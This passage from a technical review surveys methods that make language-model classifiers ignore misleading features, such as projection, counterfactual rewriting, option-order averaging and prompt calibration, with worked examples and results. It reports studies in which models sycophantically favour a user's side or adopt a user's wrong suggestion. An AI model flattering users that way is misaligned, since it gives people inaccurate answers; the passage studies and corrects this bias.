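The closest published counterpart for text removes a general preference for certain labels, not reliance on a feature of a particular input. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (He, Long and Roy, 2024) applies this correction to RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. The method uses GPT-4 to write meaningless inputs, such as "A message without purpose", and follows each one with "It is about" and a blank. It then uses gradient steps to make the possible label words equally likely in the blank, changing only the constant offsets in the network's layers, about 0.1% of its parameters.

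He and colleagues use a loss that reverses the order of the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, the reversed divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. Its derivative with respect to the log-odds is p − 0.5, which grows from 0.40 at 90% to 0.49 at 99%, so it pushes hardest on very confident predictions. The loss also includes a term for the average prediction over a batch of inputs. They warn that too much tuning can make the model give uniform answers to everything, and they stop after one batch for tasks without labelled examples.

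With no worked examples in the prompt, the average score across eight classification tasks rose from 44.3% to 54.0%. One Twitter dataset accounted for 4.0 of those 9.7 points. Reweighting the model's output probabilities alone raised the average to 51.1%, so most of the improvement didn't require gradient steps.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, pursued the same objective by search. They built the prompt from labelled examples, adding at each step the example that most raised the entropy of the model's prediction on "[N/A]". Prompts with higher entropy generally gave more accurate answers on real inputs. The search needs only label probabilities, so it works with some commercial models.

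Neither text method would remove the grader's reliance on the user's remark. Meaningless inputs show whether the model tends to say "correct" in general, but they contain no remark for it to follow. Both methods also make one correction per task, while SEraser makes one per input. No published method appears to tune a language model's prompt separately for each input on the part of that input that should not decide the answer.

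The premise that the model already has what it needs is also less secure for text. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models factual questions without answer options, and the models answered 34.9% correctly. The researchers then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time with four options, and made every wrong option more famous than the right one, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The models chose the right answer only 52.0% of the time, so they didn't always use knowledge they had. They may not have known the answers to the other 65.1% of the original questions, in which case correcting for fame would not help.

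It is unclear how much of the loss comes from fame, because adding options may also mislead a model. Across all the questions, Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with famous ones. Abdallah and colleagues also point out that when the wrong options were less famous than the right one, the models correctly answered about 29% of the questions they had missed, but guessing among four options would succeed 25% of the time. The evidence is clearer for some larger models. Replacing random wrong options with famous ones lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

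## Removing misleading directions from internal representations

A classifier turns its input into a list of numbers, the *representation*, before it gives an answer. If a spurious feature shifts these numbers in a consistent direction, one can estimate that direction and remove it from the representation at test time. This requires access to the representation but no gradient steps.

### How a projection removes a feature

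Suppose a text has the representation (1, −3), where the first coordinate reflects the label-relevant content and the second the spurious feature. The classifier adds the coordinates and predicts the positive class if the sum is above zero. The correct class is positive, but the sum is −2, so the classifier predicts the negative class.

To remove a direction e of length 1 from a representation z, one subtracts the part of z that lies along it:

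ẑ = z − (z · e)e.

The result depends on which direction one removes:

| Direction removed | New representation | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −3) | −2 | Negative (wrong) |
| Second axis, (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | Positive (right) |
| Diagonal, (1, 1) | (2, −2) | 0 | Undecided |

Removing the diagonal makes the classifier useless for every text, because its weights also point along the diagonal, so the sum is always zero.

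The method achieves counterfactual invariance if it removes the right direction. If changing the spurious feature moves the representation from z to z + te, for some amount t, the projection removes te, so every version of the text gets the same prediction.

Estimating the direction by comparing texts that differ in the feature gives the wrong result when the feature correlates with the label. Suppose the first coordinate is +1 for attorneys and −1 for paralegals, and the second is +1 for men and −1 for women. If 80% of the men are attorneys and 80% of the women are paralegals, the average representation is (0.6, 1) for men and (−0.6, −1) for women. The difference points along (0.6, 1), not along the second axis. If a classifier gives both coordinates a weight of 1, removing this direction changes its effective weights to 0.29 and −0.18, so being a man now lowers the score for attorney. With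 a perfect correlation, the estimated direction would be (1, 1).

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes how iterative null-space projection can fail. This method trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. In one case, the first round damages the features needed for the task and leaves the unwanted concept untouched. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) tries to avoid this problem by estimating the spurious and task-relevant directions together.

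Erasing every trace of the feature would also be the wrong goal. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives an example in which the relevant content predicts the unwanted concept, so complete erasure would remove both. In the biographies, job duties would still predict gender 80% of the time after a perfect correction. Linear erasure can also remove too little. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept afterward. This matters most for edits in the middle of a network, because the later layers are nonlinear.

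### Finding the direction by editing the input

*Causal trimming*, the method of Liu and colleagues, estimates the direction from edited versions of a single input. The classifier has one vector of weights per class, called a *prototype*, and scores each class by the dot product of its prototype with the representation. The method works as follows:

1. Make n versions of the input that change the spurious feature and keep the label-relevant content.
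2. Compute the representations of the original and the edited versions, and find the m directions along which they vary most.
3. Remove those directions from the original's representation.
4. Remove them from the prototypes too.
5. Average the trimmed prototypes over the batch, and update a running average over all batches so far.
6. Predict the class whose averaged prototype has the largest dot product with the trimmed representation.

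The second step uses *principal component analysis*. Its first component is the direction e along which the representations zᵢ vary most, which is the one that maximises Σᵢ ((zᵢ − z̄) · e)², where z̄ is the average representation. If the edits turn (1, −3) into (1, 1) and (1, 2), only the second coordinate varies, so the first component is the second axis. A correlation between gender and occupation across the dataset can't bias this estimate, because all the versions describe the same person.

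The estimate can still be wrong if the edits disturb the relevant content. If they produced (3, −1) and (5, 1), both coordinates would change together and the analysis would return the diagonal. Even perfect edits would return the diagonal if the model encoded the spurious feature along it, and removing that direction would also remove relevant content. Liu and colleagues' argument that trimming preserves this content therefore assumes that the two kinds of feature lie in orthogonal directions, though their models' training did not enforce this.

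Step 4 has no effect by itself. The trimmed representation has no component along the removed directions, so its dot product with a prototype is the same whether or not one trims the prototype. The averaging in step 5 is what changes the predictions. After i batches, the running average for class j is

q̄ⱼ ← ((i − 1)/i) q̄ⱼ + (1/i) q̂ⱼ,

where q̂ⱼ is the trimmed prototype from the latest batch. If the method has removed a certain direction for half of the inputs so far, the averaged prototype keeps half of its original weight there. A direction missed for one text therefore still counts for less if the method found it for others.

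### When trimming corrects an error

With two classes, the classifier's score is A + B, where A comes from the removed directions and B from everything else. Liu and colleagues prove that trimming corrects an error if A favours the wrong class, B favours the right one, and A is larger in absolute value. In the first example, A is −3 and B is 1.

A correct prediction stays correct after trimming if A contributes nothing or favours the wrong class. If A favours the right class, the prediction stays correct only if B does too. For example, a positive text with representation (−1, 3) is classified correctly because its sum is 2, but trimming the second axis leaves −1, which gives the wrong answer. Any method that ignores a feature loses accuracy in this way when the feature happens to be helpful. A user can't check these conditions without the label, and they describe trimming with a single input's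 own directions, not with the running average.

### Results on text

Liu and colleagues tested causal trimming on 133,782 comments from CivilComments, where toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. For each edit, they inserted a sentence before or after the comment, such as "This is a post about women and men." ChatGPT wrote 80 of these sentences, each naming all the groups in one category: gender, sexuality, religion or race. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

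| Classifier | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 55.4% | 71.8% |
| BERT, a larger one | 67.6% | 69.8% |
| A model trained with the inserted sentences | 64.6% | 68.8% |

DistilBERT's 16.4-point gain is the largest improvement on text from any method described so far, but BERT gained only 2.1 points. Trimming only the representation, without averaging, brought DistilBERT to 67.8%, which is the relevant figure for someone with a single input. Using only the averaged prototypes gave 62.4%.

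None of the other adaptation methods exceeded 56.6% worst-group accuracy. Tent, which minimises entropy, left it unchanged, and SHOT, which trains on the model's own confident predictions, lowered it to 13.9%. When Liu and colleagues also used the trimmed predictions to guide gradient updates to the model, accuracy reached 72.0%, only 0.2 points higher than without the updates.

The improvement may not come from ignoring group mentions. If the worst group consisted of toxic comments that the classifier missed, making the classifier more likely to label any comment toxic would be enough to raise worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy would help rule this out, but Liu and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy for this dataset. Each edit also mentions a group by adding a polite, neutral sentence, so the main direction of change could reflect the comment's tone or length. Repeating the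 test with inserted sentences about the weather would help separate these explanations.

The method also has settings that are hard to choose without labels. Liu and colleagues used labelled test data to choose how many edits to make and how many directions to remove, and tuned the competing methods in the same way. The comparison is fair, but the accuracies are probably higher than a user without labels would get. On images of tissue that may contain tumours, removing only the first component found with general-purpose edits lowered accuracy. Starting from the second component raised accuracy from 62.3% to as much as 79.7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first component contained relevant content, which would contradict the method's premise that the largest change is the spurious one.

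Causal trimming is also slow because it needs many edits per input. Liu and colleagues found that 128 or more were enough, while small numbers often failed. With 128 edits, classifying 724 bird recordings took 112 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for the fastest alternatives.

### Taking the direction from a description

RoboShot, which outperformed SEraser on Tiny-ImageNet, works without edited inputs. In *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) find the misleading directions by asking a language model for the spurious differences between the classes. For waterbirds and landbirds, the answer might be "water background" and "land background". The classifier's text encoder turns both phrases into vectors, and RoboShot removes the direction of their difference from the classifier's internal representations. It can also strengthen directions for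 relevant differences, such as beak length.

The description doesn't have to be perfect. Adila and colleagues give the example of a landbird over water whose representation is 0.7 "water" plus 0.3 "landbird". The classifier wrongly picks "waterbird", scoring it at 0.1 and "landbird" at −0.1. Removing an imprecise direction, 0.9 "water" plus 0.1 "landbird", leaves −0.02 "water" and 0.22 "landbird". The classifier then correctly picks "landbird", scoring it at 0.14 and "waterbird" at −0.14.

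For text, Adila and colleagues only removed directions, because helpful and harmful differences were harder to tell apart than in images. They classified texts using representations from BERT and from Ada, an OpenAI model, without training a classifier. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after removal.

| Dataset | Source of the directions | BERT | Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Dataset's labels of the groups mentioned | 33.3% → 42.3% | 43.2% → 44.9% |
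| HateXplain (hate speech) | Dataset's labels of the groups mentioned | 0.0% → 14.0% | 14.3% → 21.1% |
| Amazon reviews | Language model | 64.2% → 64.4% | 63.4% → 63.8% |
| Gender Bias | Language model | 83.7% → 84.9% | 60.0% → 60.1% |

The larger gains all came from datasets in which people had labelled the spurious feature. When a language model supplied the directions, the gain was at most 1.2 points. These results give some support to projection on text, but little evidence that a language model can find the right directions by itself. The image results are more encouraging on that point, though mixed. On Waterbirds, RoboShot raised one version of CLIP from 27.9% to 54.4% but lowered ALIGN, another vision-language model, from 50.3% to 41.0%.

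### Separating the features during training

Both methods assume that the trained model already keeps the two kinds of feature reasonably separate. Causal fine-tuning instead trains the model to separate them. Despite the title of a 2025 workshop paper on it, *Causal Fine-Tuning of Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Test Time Adaptation*, most of the method takes place during training and needs labels.

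Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, start with two copies of BERT. They freeze one and fine-tune the other on labelled texts. From the two copies' representations, r₀ and r₁, they learn a stable part C by minimising

‖p(c | r₀) − p(c | r₁)‖² − H(p(c | r₀)) − H(p(c | r₁)),

averaged over the training texts. The first term makes C agree across the two copies, and the entropy terms prevent it from becoming the same for every text. The idea is that fine-tuning introduces the shortcut, so whatever both copies share is more likely to be stable. A second part, Φ, summarises surface features from the model's first layer. A small network then learns to predict the label from C and Φ together.

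After training, Yu and colleagues discard the frozen copy. At test time, the model keeps each text's own C but replaces its Φ with those of other texts in the batch. It does this 20 times and averages the predictions, which approximates

Σ p(y | C, Φ′) p(Φ′), summed over the possible values Φ′.

Under this method, the grader would judge each solution's working alongside remarks from 20 other submissions. This stage requires no gradient steps, but the method can't be used with only a finished model, which has no separate C and Φ. Someone with a single input would also need stored values of Φ from other texts.

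Yu and colleagues tested the method on product and restaurant reviews. They added the name of a website, Amazon or Yelp, to the reviews, and the name agreed with the sentiment 90% of the time in training. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which guessing would score about 50 here.

| Method | Name agrees 90% of the time | Name agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 37.8 |
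| Averaging weights from several points in training | 91.3 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 49.2 |
| C alone | 91.1 | 42.3 |
| C and Φ, without the swapping | 90.0 | 15.1 |

Swapping matters a great deal in a model trained this way and works better than discarding Φ. But the model's scores still differ between the two columns, whereas a predictor with invariant risk would score about the same in both, so most of the reliance on the website's name remains. Weight averaging, which isn't designed to address shortcuts, did almost as well. In a second experiment, which used common words such as "and" and "the" as the spurious feature, weight averaging scored 62.9 on Yelp reviews when the correlation reversed, compared with 58.4 for causal fine-tuning. Causal fine-tuning moved slightly ahead on Amazon reviews only when Yu and colleagues made the injected signal four or eight times stronger.

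The separation also depends on the two copies being different. When Yu and colleagues replaced the frozen copy's representation with a duplicate of the fine-tuned one, the score with the correlation reversed fell to 37.2, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Whether a direction can be identified from behaviour

A *steering vector* is a direction added to a language model's representation to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that one can't identify a unique steering vector for a trait from the model's behaviour. A small step of size α along a vector v changes the model's output by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the representation. If a nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then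 J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v + v₀ has approximately the same effect as adding v. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors produce approximately the same behaviour.

Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B covered five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the measured trait by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Vectors extracted by two different methods also gave similar trait scores, even though they pointed in quite different directions.

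However, the random vectors did affect the output, in ways that the trait measurements mostly did not detect. When the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, it shifted the model's scores for the next word by 54 to 105% as much as steering had.

The mathematical argument is sound for adding vectors, but it doesn't carry over directly to removing them, because two directions can have the same effect when added and different effects when removed. Suppose the representation in the first example has a third coordinate that the classifier ignores, making it (1, −3, 1) with a score that is still −2. Adding either (0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1) raises the score by 1, so we can't distinguish the two steering vectors by their effect on the output. Projecting out (0, 1, 0) leaves (1, 0, 1), with a score of 1. Projecting out (0, 1, 1) leaves (1, −2, 2), with a score of −1, which is still wrong.

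This is a reason not to remove a direction merely because adding it had the desired effect. Causal trimming instead chooses directions based on how edits change the representation, but it doesn't account for which of those changes affect the classifier. If an edit moved the second and third coordinates equally, principal component analysis would return (0, 1, 1), and trimming would remove only a third of the spurious feature's contribution to the score.

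Venkatesh and Kurapath say their result limits what one can conclude about a direction's meaning, not whether steering works. The same caution applies to projection, because many different directions could correct the same errors. Higher worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the removed direction represented demographic groups. A more direct test would be to remove the direction, replace one group's name with another's in new comments, and count how often the swap changes the classifier's prediction.

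## Rewriting the input with the misleading attribute replaced

In *out-of-context prompting*, a method that Cotta and Maddison published in 2025, the model rewrites the input with a randomly chosen value of the misleading attribute, then classifies the rewritten text. The method needs only a model that accepts and returns text, whereas removing a direction requires access to the numbers inside the model. It takes several queries, so it is only worthwhile if approaches that take fewer, such as telling the model to ignore the attribute, don't work.

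### Telling the model to ignore the attribute

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. The test used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a *blinded* version that mentioned neither. The table shows the average absolute difference in the log-odds of "yes" between the eight versions and the blinded one.

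| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only this redacted version (original still in the conversation) | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instructions did reduce the average differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under the first three. These shifts don't necessarily change decisions, since going from 99% to 99.99% "yes" is a shift of 4.6 in log-odds.

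Instructions can also overcorrect. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, gave the model both sides' accounts, and varied which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by 9.34 in log-odds. When they told it not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side by 5.94.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that anti-bias prompts failed when hiring tasks included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12%. They tested several commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

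Sending the redacted text to a fresh copy of the model was more effective. When Christian and Mazor showed the original model this copy's answer, significant differences between races and genders disappeared. In the disputes, however, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Using the copy's answer directly would avoid this discrepancy.

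### Deleting the user's opinion

In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) asked a model to extract the unbiased part of the user's text, then gave the model only that part to answer. In one example, the user asked which actor performs with the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp. Llama 2 70B agreed, but after it removed the suggestion, it correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

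Llama 2 70B was tested on 200 factual questions, each with an added opinion that suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one or rejected the right one. Its accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 82.0% on the same questions without opinions. Rewriting the questions with System 2 Attention raised accuracy to 80.3%, recovering nearly all of the loss. Adding "Answer in an unbiased way" to the original prompt raised it to only 71.7%, and with that instruction accuracy was still 38% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Giving the model both the original and rewritten questions raised accuracy to 74.5%, which again suggests that the misleading text has to be removed.

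Deletion was relatively easy here because every opinion was a separate sentence with fixed wording. A second experiment shows that rewriting can remove too much. The model commented on arguments that users claimed to like, dislike or have written, and GPT-4 rated the comments' objectivity out of 5. The rating was 2.23 with the users' opinions, 3.0 without them, and 3.82 with System 2 Attention. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that rewriting also removed slanted language from the arguments themselves. That made the comments more neutral, but it would be a mistake if the user wanted a response to the argument as written.

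### Replacing gender in a biography

Deletion may work less well for gender, because a biography without names or pronouns may be an unusual input for the model. Out-of-context prompting therefore removes the signs of gender and then adds new ones. Suppose Robin's biography reads: "He argues appeals at a large firm and used to captain the men's rugby team." The method works as follows:

1. Ask the model to guess Robin's occupation. This guess serves as the stratum, which the rewriting should preserve.
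2. Ask the model to hide Robin's gender. The result might be: "This person argues appeals at a large firm and used to captain a sports team."
3. Draw "man" or "woman" at random, with equal chances.
4. Ask the model to add the drawn gender. If it is "woman", the result might be: "She argues appeals at a large firm and used to captain the women's hockey team."
5. Ask the model to classify the new biography.
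6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, usually three times in all, and return the majority answer.

Cotta and Maddison separate removal from insertion because a model that does both at once may miss subtle references to gender. It might change "he" to "she" but leave Robin as captain of the men's team. The removal step makes the model look for every sign of gender before it has anything to insert. They also choose the wording of both requests at random from three alternatives to make the rewritten texts more varied.

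Models sometimes leave traces of the attribute they redact. Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write redacted prompts for a fresh copy of itself. When they told it to ignore race and gender, its prompts never stated the person's gender but kept gendered pronouns 33% of the time. The insertion step gives the model a second chance to correct these pronouns, because they should all match the gender drawn as the replacement.

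The cost is substantial. Three repetitions of removal, insertion and classification, plus the initial guess, take ten queries instead of one.

### What the guarantee requires

Cotta and Maddison's Theorem 1 states that a prediction made from one rewritten text is stratified invariant, meaning that within each stratum the mix of predictions doesn't depend on the original gender. X(z) is the text that a person would have with gender z, z⁺ is the drawn gender, and X⁺ is the rewritten text. The proof rests on

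P(X⁺ = x⁺ | S = s) = Σₓ P(X(z⁺) = x⁺ | X(z) = x, S = s) P(X(z) = x | S = s) = P(X(z⁺) = x⁺ | S = s).

The first factor in the sum is the probability that the editor turns text x into x⁺, and the second is the share of people in the stratum whose original text is x. Summing the product of the two over all original texts gives the share of people in the stratum whose text would be x⁺ if they had gender z⁺. The original gender z no longer appears, so it can't affect the mix of predictions.

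For example, suppose all biographies of male attorneys are identical, while half of those of female attorneys mention hockey and the other half mention netball. The model classifies everyone as an attorney except the women whose biographies mention netball. Without rewriting, it therefore classifies 100% of the men and 50% of the women as attorneys. The table shows the results with a perfect editor.

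| Original version | "Attorney" from one rewriting | "Attorney" from a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 75% | 84% |
| Woman, hockey | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, netball | 50% | 50% |
| All women | 75% | 75% |

A man's biography stays a man's if the draw is "man", which happens half of the time. Otherwise it becomes a woman's, with hockey or netball equally likely, so the chance of "attorney" is 50% plus 25%, or 75%. A woman's biography keeps its sport if the draw is "woman" and becomes the standard man's biography if the draw is "man". With one rewriting, the chance of "attorney" averages 75% for both genders, as the theorem requires.

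The last column shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to the majority vote. Cotta and Maddison recommend the vote because single rewritings give noisy predictions. But the vote raises a 75% chance to about 84% and leaves chances of 50% and 100% unchanged, which creates a nine-point gap between men and women, much smaller than the original gap of 50 points. Reporting the share of the three answers that were "attorney", instead of the majority answer, would keep the two averages equal.

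The theorem also depends on three conditions that a language model may not meet:

- *The text and the stratum reveal the attribute.* Otherwise the editor can't tell which version it has received. This is plausible for gender in biographies.
- *The editor samples true counterfactuals.* It must produce each possible version as often as it would occur among people with that original text. If the editor in the example gave hockey to every man it rewrote as a woman, one rewriting would produce "attorney" for 100% of the men and still 75% of the women. The same model rewrites and classifies, so its stereotypes can enter at both stages.
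- *The stratum is known.* In the biographies it is the label, so the model has to guess it.

Guessing the stratum can bring the shortcut back. The model passes its guess to both rewriting steps as secret information, with instructions to preserve the occupation but not state it. Suppose it guesses that Robin is an attorney when the biography describes a man and a paralegal when it describes a woman. The editor would then try to preserve a different occupation in each case, so the rewritten job duties could differ. Cotta and Maddison leave users to judge whether the guesses are good enough.

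### Results on five datasets

Cotta and Maddison tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, released in 2023 and 2024, on five text datasets:

- *Online comments:* is the comment toxic? The attributes were gender, race and religion.
- *Biographies:* is the person a nurse or a surgeon? The attribute was gender.
- *Amazon fashion reviews:* did other users find the review helpful? The attribute was the reviewer's sentiment.
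- *Clinical notes:* does the patient have a history of alcohol abuse? The attribute was employment.
- *Decisions about people:* should the answer be yes or no, for example to a higher credit limit? The attributes were gender, race and age.

They describe all five as real-world datasets, although the last consists of synthetic questions. They test three models on each of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute, which gives 27 comparisons.

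In symbols, the bias measure described earlier is

bias = max |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Z = z₁) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Z = z₂)|,

where the maximum is over all strata s and all pairs of attribute values z₁ and z₂. If a model classified 90% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons as surgeons, and its gap for nurses was smaller, the bias would be 0.20. The table shows the bias averaged over the nine combinations, and how often each method reduced it.

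| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Comparisons with less bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 | – |
| Best instruction to avoid bias | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 14 of 27 |
| Chain-of-thought (reasoning step by step) | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 13 of 27 |
| Out-of-context prompting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 23 of 27 |

Out-of-context prompting roughly halved the average bias. In the four comparisons where it didn't help, bias was unchanged in two and rose by 0.01 and 0.02 in the other two. Bias fell most on the Amazon reviews with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 0.60 to 0.19. None of the other five instructions reduced bias in more than ten comparisons.

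Most of the individual reductions are too small to be convincing, given the sampling error described earlier. Their consistency across the 27 comparisons is more persuasive, though the comparisons aren't independent because they share models and datasets. Cotta and Maddison also found reductions on nearly all tasks in four sizes of Qwen 1.5, from 4 to 72 billion parameters.

The majority vote does not seem to explain the improvement. To save money, Cotta and Maddison used only one rewriting with GPT-4 Turbo, and bias still fell in eight of the nine comparisons.

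A method could also reduce bias by destroying the relevant content, so they measured *macro F1*. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages these scores over the labels. On average, macro F1 changed by no more than 0.05 from the ordinary prompt. The largest change was 0.10, for GPT-4 Turbo on the online comments. They could not run this check on the decisions about people, which have no right answers, even though a model that answered "yes" to every question there would have zero bias.

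The Amazon reviews also show how difficult counterfactual edits can be. To turn a complaint about a dress into praise, the editor has to change the review's claims about the dress, and those claims may be what made the review helpful. Low bias after such an edit doesn't show that the editor kept the relevant content.

In the semantic-leakage test described earlier, out-of-context prompting made GPT-4o mini more consistent in all three tasks, though not fully consistent. An instruction to be unbiased improved consistency in only one task. However, the test supplied out-of-context prompting with true background facts as the stratum, which a user would rarely have.

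These experiments don't show how much the method would help current models, which may have less bias to remove. Matton and colleagues retested it on six models, including Gemma 3 from 2025, and also found that it improved on the ordinary prompt.

### Averaging over the orders of answer options

For multiple-choice questions, the editor can be perfect because it only has to move the options, so it can't alter their meaning or reveal a stereotype. One common method uses the four *cyclic* orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which put every option in every position once. The user averages each option's probability over the four orders and picks the option with the highest average. If the model adds a fixed amount to the score of the first option, each option gets that advantage once.

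In *Bits or permutations?*, a compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B answered a question about what would be most useful in a power failure, with the options in four different orders. It chose the first option every time. But averaged over the four orders, the probability was 0.38 for the right answer, flashlights and batteries, and 0.24 for the next most probable option.

The table shows accuracy on 1,200 questions per model, and how often the answer changed between the original order and its reverse, averaged over their cyclic shifts.

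| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders | Answer changes, one order | Answer changes, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4% | 54.8% | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, compressed to 4 bits | 35.1% | 47.8% | 64.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% | 71.2% | 27.7% | 15.3% |

Averaging helped most where the model relied most on position, but the results were still quite sensitive to option order. The average is exactly invariant only to the cyclic shifts it includes. These shifts keep the options in the same sequence, apart from wrapping around at the end, so an option that looks better after a weak one keeps most of that advantage. Averaging over all 24 orders would remove the effect completely, but it would take 24 queries per question.

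*Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of audio-language models, likewise summarises earlier work on text as showing that averaging over orders consistently reduces position bias but requires extra computation. That computation is harder to justify for documents, which are longer and can appear in many more orders. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document among five positions. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.2, averaging over even the 20 cyclic orders would require 20 long queries to remove an effect of about two points.

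## How to weight predictions on rewritten inputs

Averaging over option orders gives every order the same weight, and out-of-context prompting gives every value of the attribute the same chance of being drawn. Equal weights are convenient but not always the most accurate. In *counterfactual test-time augmentation*, Matton and colleagues make one version of the input for each value of the spurious feature and take a weighted average of the model's predictions. They work out which weights are best, and when someone with only the trained model can estimate them.

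### The best weights

Let M(x) be the probability that the model gives to the positive label for a text x, and let x_z be the version of x in which the editor has set the spurious feature to z. The method predicts

f(x) = Σ_z w_z(x) M(x_z),

where the weights are never negative and add up to one. Every version of a text leads to the same set of edits, so the original value of the feature can affect the prediction only through the weights. If the weights depend on nothing but the label-relevant content C, the risk is invariant, given the assumptions about the editor and the model described earlier.

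Proposition 1 states that the average equals the best risk-invariant predictor, P(Y = 1 | C), if each weight is

w_z(x) = P(Z = z | C),

the share of training texts with this content in which the feature had the value z. The proof takes one line. A model that has learned the training data perfectly gives M(x_z) = P(Y = 1 | C, Z = z), and by the law of total probability,

Σ_z P(Z = z | C) P(Y = 1 | C, Z = z) = P(Y = 1 | C).

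Suppose the user's remark matched the label 95% of the time in training, and the working alone justifies an 80% chance that a solution is correct. The right odds are then 4 to 1, but the model multiplies them by 19 when the remark is approving and divides them by 19 when it is disapproving.

| Version | Model's prediction | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproving remark | 0.174 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
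| Approving remark | 0.987 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Weighted average | | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The best weight on the approving version is 0.77, the share of training solutions with similar working that carried approval. Of these solutions, 80% were correct and 20% were incorrect. Approval appeared on 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the incorrect ones, so the share is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. With these weights, the average prediction is 0.80, which matches the share of solutions that were correct, whereas equal weights give 0.58.

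### Why equal weights keep the ranking but lose calibration

Equal weights understate the chance that this solution is correct, but they still rank it in the right place among other solutions. By Proposition 3, any fixed weights (the same for every text) rank texts exactly as the best risk-invariant predictor does. As derived earlier, the model's log-odds for a version are the right log-odds plus a shift that depends only on the remark. If one solution has higher right log-odds than another, its prediction is higher in every version, and so is any fixed average of its predictions. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it also matches that of the best risk-invariant predictor.

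The scores themselves are wrong because the two versions pull in opposite directions:

| Right probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Solutions that score 0.58 are correct 80% of the time, a calibration gap of 22 percentage points. The gap doesn't change the verdicts here, because the average crosses 50% at the same point as the correct probability.

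That agreement depends on the two shifts being equal and opposite. In the maths experiment of Matton and colleagues, the disapproving remark accompanied 95% of the incorrect training solutions and 5% of the correct ones, and the approving and unsure remarks split the rest equally. The unsure remark therefore accompanied 47.5% of correct solutions and 2.5% of incorrect ones, which raised the odds that a solution was correct by a factor of 19, just as approval did. Because two of the three versions raise the score, weighting an ideal model's predictions equally would pass any solution with more than about a 13% chance of being correct.

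Relying on the unsure version alone would be even worse, because it would pass anything above 5%. A version that sounds neutral is therefore risky. "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct" expresses no opinion, but in these training data it was strong evidence that the solution was correct. Matton and colleagues prefer equal weights to a single neutral version because a truly neutral value may be hard to identify.

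### Estimating the weights from the probability of the text

The best weights describe the training data, which a user usually can't see. A language model does, however, assign a probability to any text, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

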